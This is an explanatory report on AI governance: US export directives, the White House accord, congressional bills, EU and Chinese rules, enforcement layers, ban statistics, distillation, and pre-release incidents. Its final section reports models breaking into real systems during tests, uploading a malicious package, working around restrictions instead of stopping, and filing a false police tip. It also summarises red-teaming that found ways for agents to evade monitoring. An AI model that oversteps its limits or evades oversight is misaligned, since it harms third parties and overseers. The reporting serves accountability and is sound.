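The description is largely right about the effect, although the law still lets a developer release a model without asking permission, and export controls restrict only foreigners' access. A company that could reliably verify nationality might have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans. But it would have had to give up its foreign customers and lock out some of its own staff, so few developers would take the risk.

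An ordinary licence would also protect the applicant better. A drug company knows which trials the regulator wants, roughly how long a decision will take and how to appeal. Developers can challenge an export directive in court, but lawsuits are slow, and the company's newest product is offline in the meantime. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that officials were choosing who got access without any law, process or oversight.

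The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In September, a coalition asked Trump to publish it, arguing in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the review process had to be public. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote again in October.

Some details came out through the companies. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) reports that the framework excludes models anyone can download, study and modify, and encourages companies to share covered models with the government as close to public release as possible. Officials would then test nearly the same version the public gets, but they would have little time to act on the results. The exclusion spares developers a review that might be hard to apply to open models, but it also means officials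 would not use the framework to review those releases, which nobody can reverse.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed that companies with frontier models should have four layers of control:

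1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them as well;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

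It also had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company must form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on 30 December, release a new model in February before the auditor had reached any conclusions, and still be on schedule.

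The accord leaves the release decision with the developer, and none of its four layers lets an auditor stop a launch. The accord could still make a bad decision harder to defend, because directors who had received a critical report could not later claim ignorance. That effect will depend heavily on the auditors, whom the companies are choosing themselves.

Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force. Anthropic is therefore making voluntary commitments to a group that includes one of its opponents in court.

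### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would give Commerce explicit authority to do what it did under export law in June.

Senator Adam Schiff's *MONITOR Act* would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Developers would still decide what to build and when to apply, but not whether the risk was acceptable. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That approach would then at least rest on a law that Congress had debated and could amend.

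The *FRONTIER Act* is the least prescriptive. Its original version, introduced in July, included independent audits, incident reports and requirements that varied with the size of the developer. The sponsors wanted uniform national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version would not override stronger state laws. It has no binding federal safety standards, so developers would still largely decide which safeguards are good enough, unless the government blocked a model.

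The third proposal, the *SAFE AI Act*, is a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Conner wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. In June, those conditions would have mattered more than whether the government approved models before release or blocked them afterwards. Anthropic might still have lost its models for a few days, but the Commerce Department would have had to explain its evidence.

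### How the EU and China divide the decision

Providers can release general-purpose models in the European Union without its prior approval, but they must comply with its AI Act. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation, give necessary information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

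The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. But the provider makes the first decision on release. It chooses most of the tests, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and picks the launch date.

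In China, companies need the government's cooperation to open many generative AI services to the public. Article 17 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, the internet regulator reviews these services before launch. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this review as a veto over which AI products people may use and what those products may say. It warns that American officials could likewise use advance review to extract concessions from developers who cannot earn anything until they are approved.

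China has published some pass marks. A 2024 technical standard required a service to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. A developer could run those tests itself and know roughly where it stood. Anthropic could not do that in June. However, many of the forbidden subjects are political, so a developer may not be free to decide what its chatbot says about the government.

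The Chinese measures do not cover research or services that are unavailable to the public in mainland China, so a developer there keeps more control over internal use and foreign customers than over a public chatbot on the mainland. The content tests would also be poor at finding a problem like the one Amazon reported, because a service could refuse every forbidden political question and still help someone exploit a software flaw.

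## How restrictions are enforced, and where they fail

The developer of a hosted model usually applies restrictions to what people type, whether the developer or a government set them.

### One request and six obstacles

Suppose a romance scammer wants help writing to a widow he met online. He opens an account and asks the model for a warm message to someone he has been getting to know.

An identity check may establish who the man is, or at least whose card he is using, but it reveals nothing about the widow. Developers check people who apply for a restricted model much more closely than ordinary chat users, who usually need little more than an email address to open an account. If the man uses an app that somebody else built on the model, the app's builder decides how much to check. OpenAI advises builders to make users log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the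 risk further. The codes that identify an app's users to OpenAI do not carry over between its APIs or sessions, so if a builder forgets to send a user's code again, OpenAI loses track of that user.

The man agreed not to commit fraud when he signed up. Contract terms give the developer grounds to close his account, but no way to detect the fraud. They can also cover conduct the developer can't observe, such as what a customer later does with the answers. Anthropic had little besides contract terms to rely on at the Pentagon, where it could not read the prompts.

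The model itself may refuse. It can consider the whole conversation, so it would probably object if the man mentioned that he planned to ask the widow for money, but he has no reason to mention it. Refusals can also become less dependable as a conversation goes on. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its model's safety performance can degrade in longer interactions.

A separate classifier checks the request and the answer, so a user who has persuaded the model to comply still has to get past it. But the classifier has only the same text to assess, which in this case is a love letter. Automatic checks work best on material that is harmful in itself, such as images of child sexual abuse. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of such abuse in the United States. According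 to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), 12,614 of them came from software that matches uploads against known abuse images, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Nobody could compile a similar database of fraudulent love letters, because honest people write the same things.

Monitoring accounts has a better chance, because it can reveal a pattern that no single message contains. The man may have sent the same declaration to 40 different names in a week. But monitoring takes time and works only on activity the developer can connect. If he spreads the work over ten accounts, or over two companies' models, each account will look much less suspicious. Software can also flag a conversation for human review. When OpenAI's systems detect someone planning to hurt others, reviewers read the exchange and can report an imminent threat to the police.

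As a last step, Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of breaking its policy, or slow, suspend or close the account. A user who loses an account can open another. Anthropic's policy forbids this, but someone who has already broken the policy may ignore that rule too. The user could also download an open-weight model, which runs without an account that the developer could close.

### What the published figures leave out

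Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as in the previous six months. The earlier figures below come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025 and January 2026). No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost their accounts, quotes Anthropic's count of appeals for late 2025.

| Half-year | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
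|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Anthropic does not break its bans down by reason, so the jump in 2026 does not necessarily mean that misuse rose. Anthropic tells users that it may ban them for repeated violations of the usage policy, for creating an account in a country it does not serve, or for breaking its terms of service. The total therefore counts a student who signed up from an unsupported country the same as a ransomware gang, and it may count one persistent spammer many times. The rise could also come from more users, better detection or a flood of automatic sign-ups. The steady rate of appeals is some evidence against automatic sign-ups, since people who create fake accounts in bulk have little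 reason to appeal each ban.

Developers describe kinds of misuse in separate threat reports. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that 560 had used AI to write malicious software and 54 had used it to move deeper into networks they had already entered, according to AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026). These figures are useful evidence of what attackers want from a model, but much weaker evidence of how common attackers are, because Anthropic does not say how many of the 1.45 million accounts it banned in the second half of 2025 were banned for hacking.

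According to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), OpenAI reported in February 2026 that it had banned romance scammers, accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, and influence operations, including one that had tried to smear Japan's first female prime minister. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, more than eight times Anthropic's number. The two companies differ in how many users they have, what those users can upload and how hard each company looks, so these totals don't show whose users are more likely to be abusers.

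All these figures include only what the developers caught. A developer could estimate how much it misses by hiring testers to behave like scammers, and publish how many it detected and how long that took.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 pieces of information that a developer could publish. Five of these concern the usage policy:

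- who may use the model;
- what they may use it for;
- how the developer enforces its rules;
- how often it does so;
- how the rules differ between regions.

The developers averaged 69% on these five, much better than their overall average of about 41%. But all 13 earned the two points for stating who may use the model and for what, which customers need to know anyway. On the other three, they earned 19 of 39 points, or 49%. Only Anthropic earned all five. Meta earned only the first two, so it received no credit for disclosing how it enforces its rules or how often.

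OpenAI disclosed less about enforcement in 2025 than in 2024. That earlier year, it pointed to the account of its monitoring it had published with GPT-4. Wan and colleagues found that the corresponding document for o3, a later model, was much sparser.

This index scores disclosure, so a developer could earn all five points while enforcing its rules badly. Publishing only the total number of bans may be enough to earn the point on frequency. The 2025 edition also dropped earlier questions about whether developers justify their enforcement decisions and let users appeal, so the index cannot show whether users are getting better explanations.

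### Leaked weights, unapproved users and false purposes

Most of these obstacles disappear if the model's weights leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers whose applications it approved, and within about a week copies were circulating publicly. Each approved researcher had a complete copy, so the restriction depended on all of them. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of letting a copy escape, the chance that at least one does is 63%. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

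Unapproved people can gain access to a hosted model even when its weights are secure. The Next Web reports that a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration. According to Fortune (2026), the group still had access when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

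Anthropic was in a better position than Meta had been, because it could still cut off the group's access. But although Anthropic had carefully chosen about 50 organisations, people got in by a route that had little to do with that choice. Contractors, suppliers and partners' employees can all provide such a route. Monitoring for dangerous requests may not catch a stranger who asks harmless questions, so a developer also has to look for users it doesn't recognise.

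Other people misstate their purpose to get approval or an answer. Anthropic permits security testing on a system if its owner has agreed, but the user's word is usually the only evidence the model has of that agreement. The company could ask for a signed letter from the owner. That would be reasonable before a week-long test of a bank but impractical for thousands of routine questions a day, and a determined criminal could forge the letter.

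### Distillation

A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers to harmless questions, such as school maths problems, which a classifier that looks for weapons will not flag. The developer has to identify the competitor from the volume of questions, the range of subjects or links between accounts, and the competitor can make this harder by buying access through resellers.

OpenAI argues that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. If so, an ability that a developer has offered only behind filters could appear in an open-weight model that has no filters. OpenAI's rules of November 2026 forbid customers to use its models to prepare or select training data for a substitute model, or to score the substitute's answers. The rules apply even if another company does the training. Anthropic likewise bans training on its models' output without permission,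 as well as unauthorised resale and services that pass requests through consumer subscriptions.

OpenAI still allows customers to evaluate and compare models. A company might send 10,000 questions as a legitimate benchmark, then use the answers for training on its own computers a month later. Until then, OpenAI would see the same traffic as it would from a company that only ran the benchmark. OpenAI's rule covers the later training, but OpenAI would need other evidence to prove that it happened.

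On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

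Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, which answers the charge that the technique is improper. The complaint that these companies used it on models whose suppliers' terms forbid it remains unanswered.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, catching distillers could add months to the delay before a comparable open-weight model appears, which would help developers that withhold a model to give defenders time. It would add less if distillation is only one factor, because the Chinese companies would make most of the progress on their own.

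### Refusing and banning the wrong people

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct interventions, but most were probably mistakes, at least from the user's point of view. Suppose the classifiers intervened in 4% of sessions and one session in 1,000 was dangerous. Out of 100,000 sessions, they would interrupt 4,000, and at most 100 of those interruptions would be justified.

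Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the rules. This is a sensible policy for such a strict filter. A user who triggers the filter can continue with the weaker model's answer.

A wrongful ban harms the user much more. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned about 42,000 bans on appeal, or 10.6% of the 398,000 appeals it received, up from about 1,700, or 3.3%, in the previous half-year. The increase could mean that its bans had become less accurate or that its reviewers had become more lenient.

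The 42,000 reversals amount to only 0.4% of all bans, but many people never appeal. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have banned about 1.2 million accounts by mistake. The true number is probably lower, since people have more reason to appeal when they have done nothing wrong. It could still be well above 42,000, because some wrongly banned users will have moved to another chatbot instead of appealing. Both estimates assume that Anthropic decided the appeals correctly.

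Banned users of Anthropic's chat service can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form, and they can still export their data. No AI Lockout, a campaign, complains that ordinary users are left with "a form and silence" while a public post can sometimes get a company's attention. The campaign attracts people with grievances, so its complaints do not show how typical that experience is. Its demand for a real reason and a real review is still reasonable, because users who don't know which rule Anthropic thinks they broke can hardly show that they didn't break it.

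Enforcement also restricts people who want to find weaknesses in the safeguards. OpenAI prohibits unsolicited safety testing, and Anthropic forbids users to get around its safeguards without prior authorisation. The companies have a reason to restrict testing, since a researcher's attempts to defeat a filter look much like an attacker's. But criminals ignore these rules, while an outsider who suspects that a filter is weak needs permission to test it from the company that built it.

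### Incidents before release

Most of these safeguards control how outsiders access a model and do little to limit what the model does while the developer is still testing it or using it internally.

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it did not find that they had tried to conceal anything.

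Other developers had similar accidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had done the same to three companies, The Indian Express reported in September.

Stricter release rules would not have prevented these break-ins. Developers test hacking ability partly to decide what they can safely release, so they have to run the tests before that decision, and the tests have to give the model something to attack. The test environment therefore has to provide the protection, and in Anthropic's cases it failed because of an ordinary configuration mistake.

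In October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should prevent a repeat during tests, but it also makes the tests less like the conditions in which customers will use the models.

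Even a good filter screens only the traffic that passes through it. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That is about 400,000 a day. The filters were on for customers, so tests of the public service would not have revealed the gap.

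OpenAI's internal monitoring had gaps as well. Two researchers, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents in July. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error.

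OpenAI now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Starting with the most capable models makes sense because they could do the most damage, but such a cutoff would probably exclude a model like Haiku 4.5, which needed no unusual ability to send the police a false tip.
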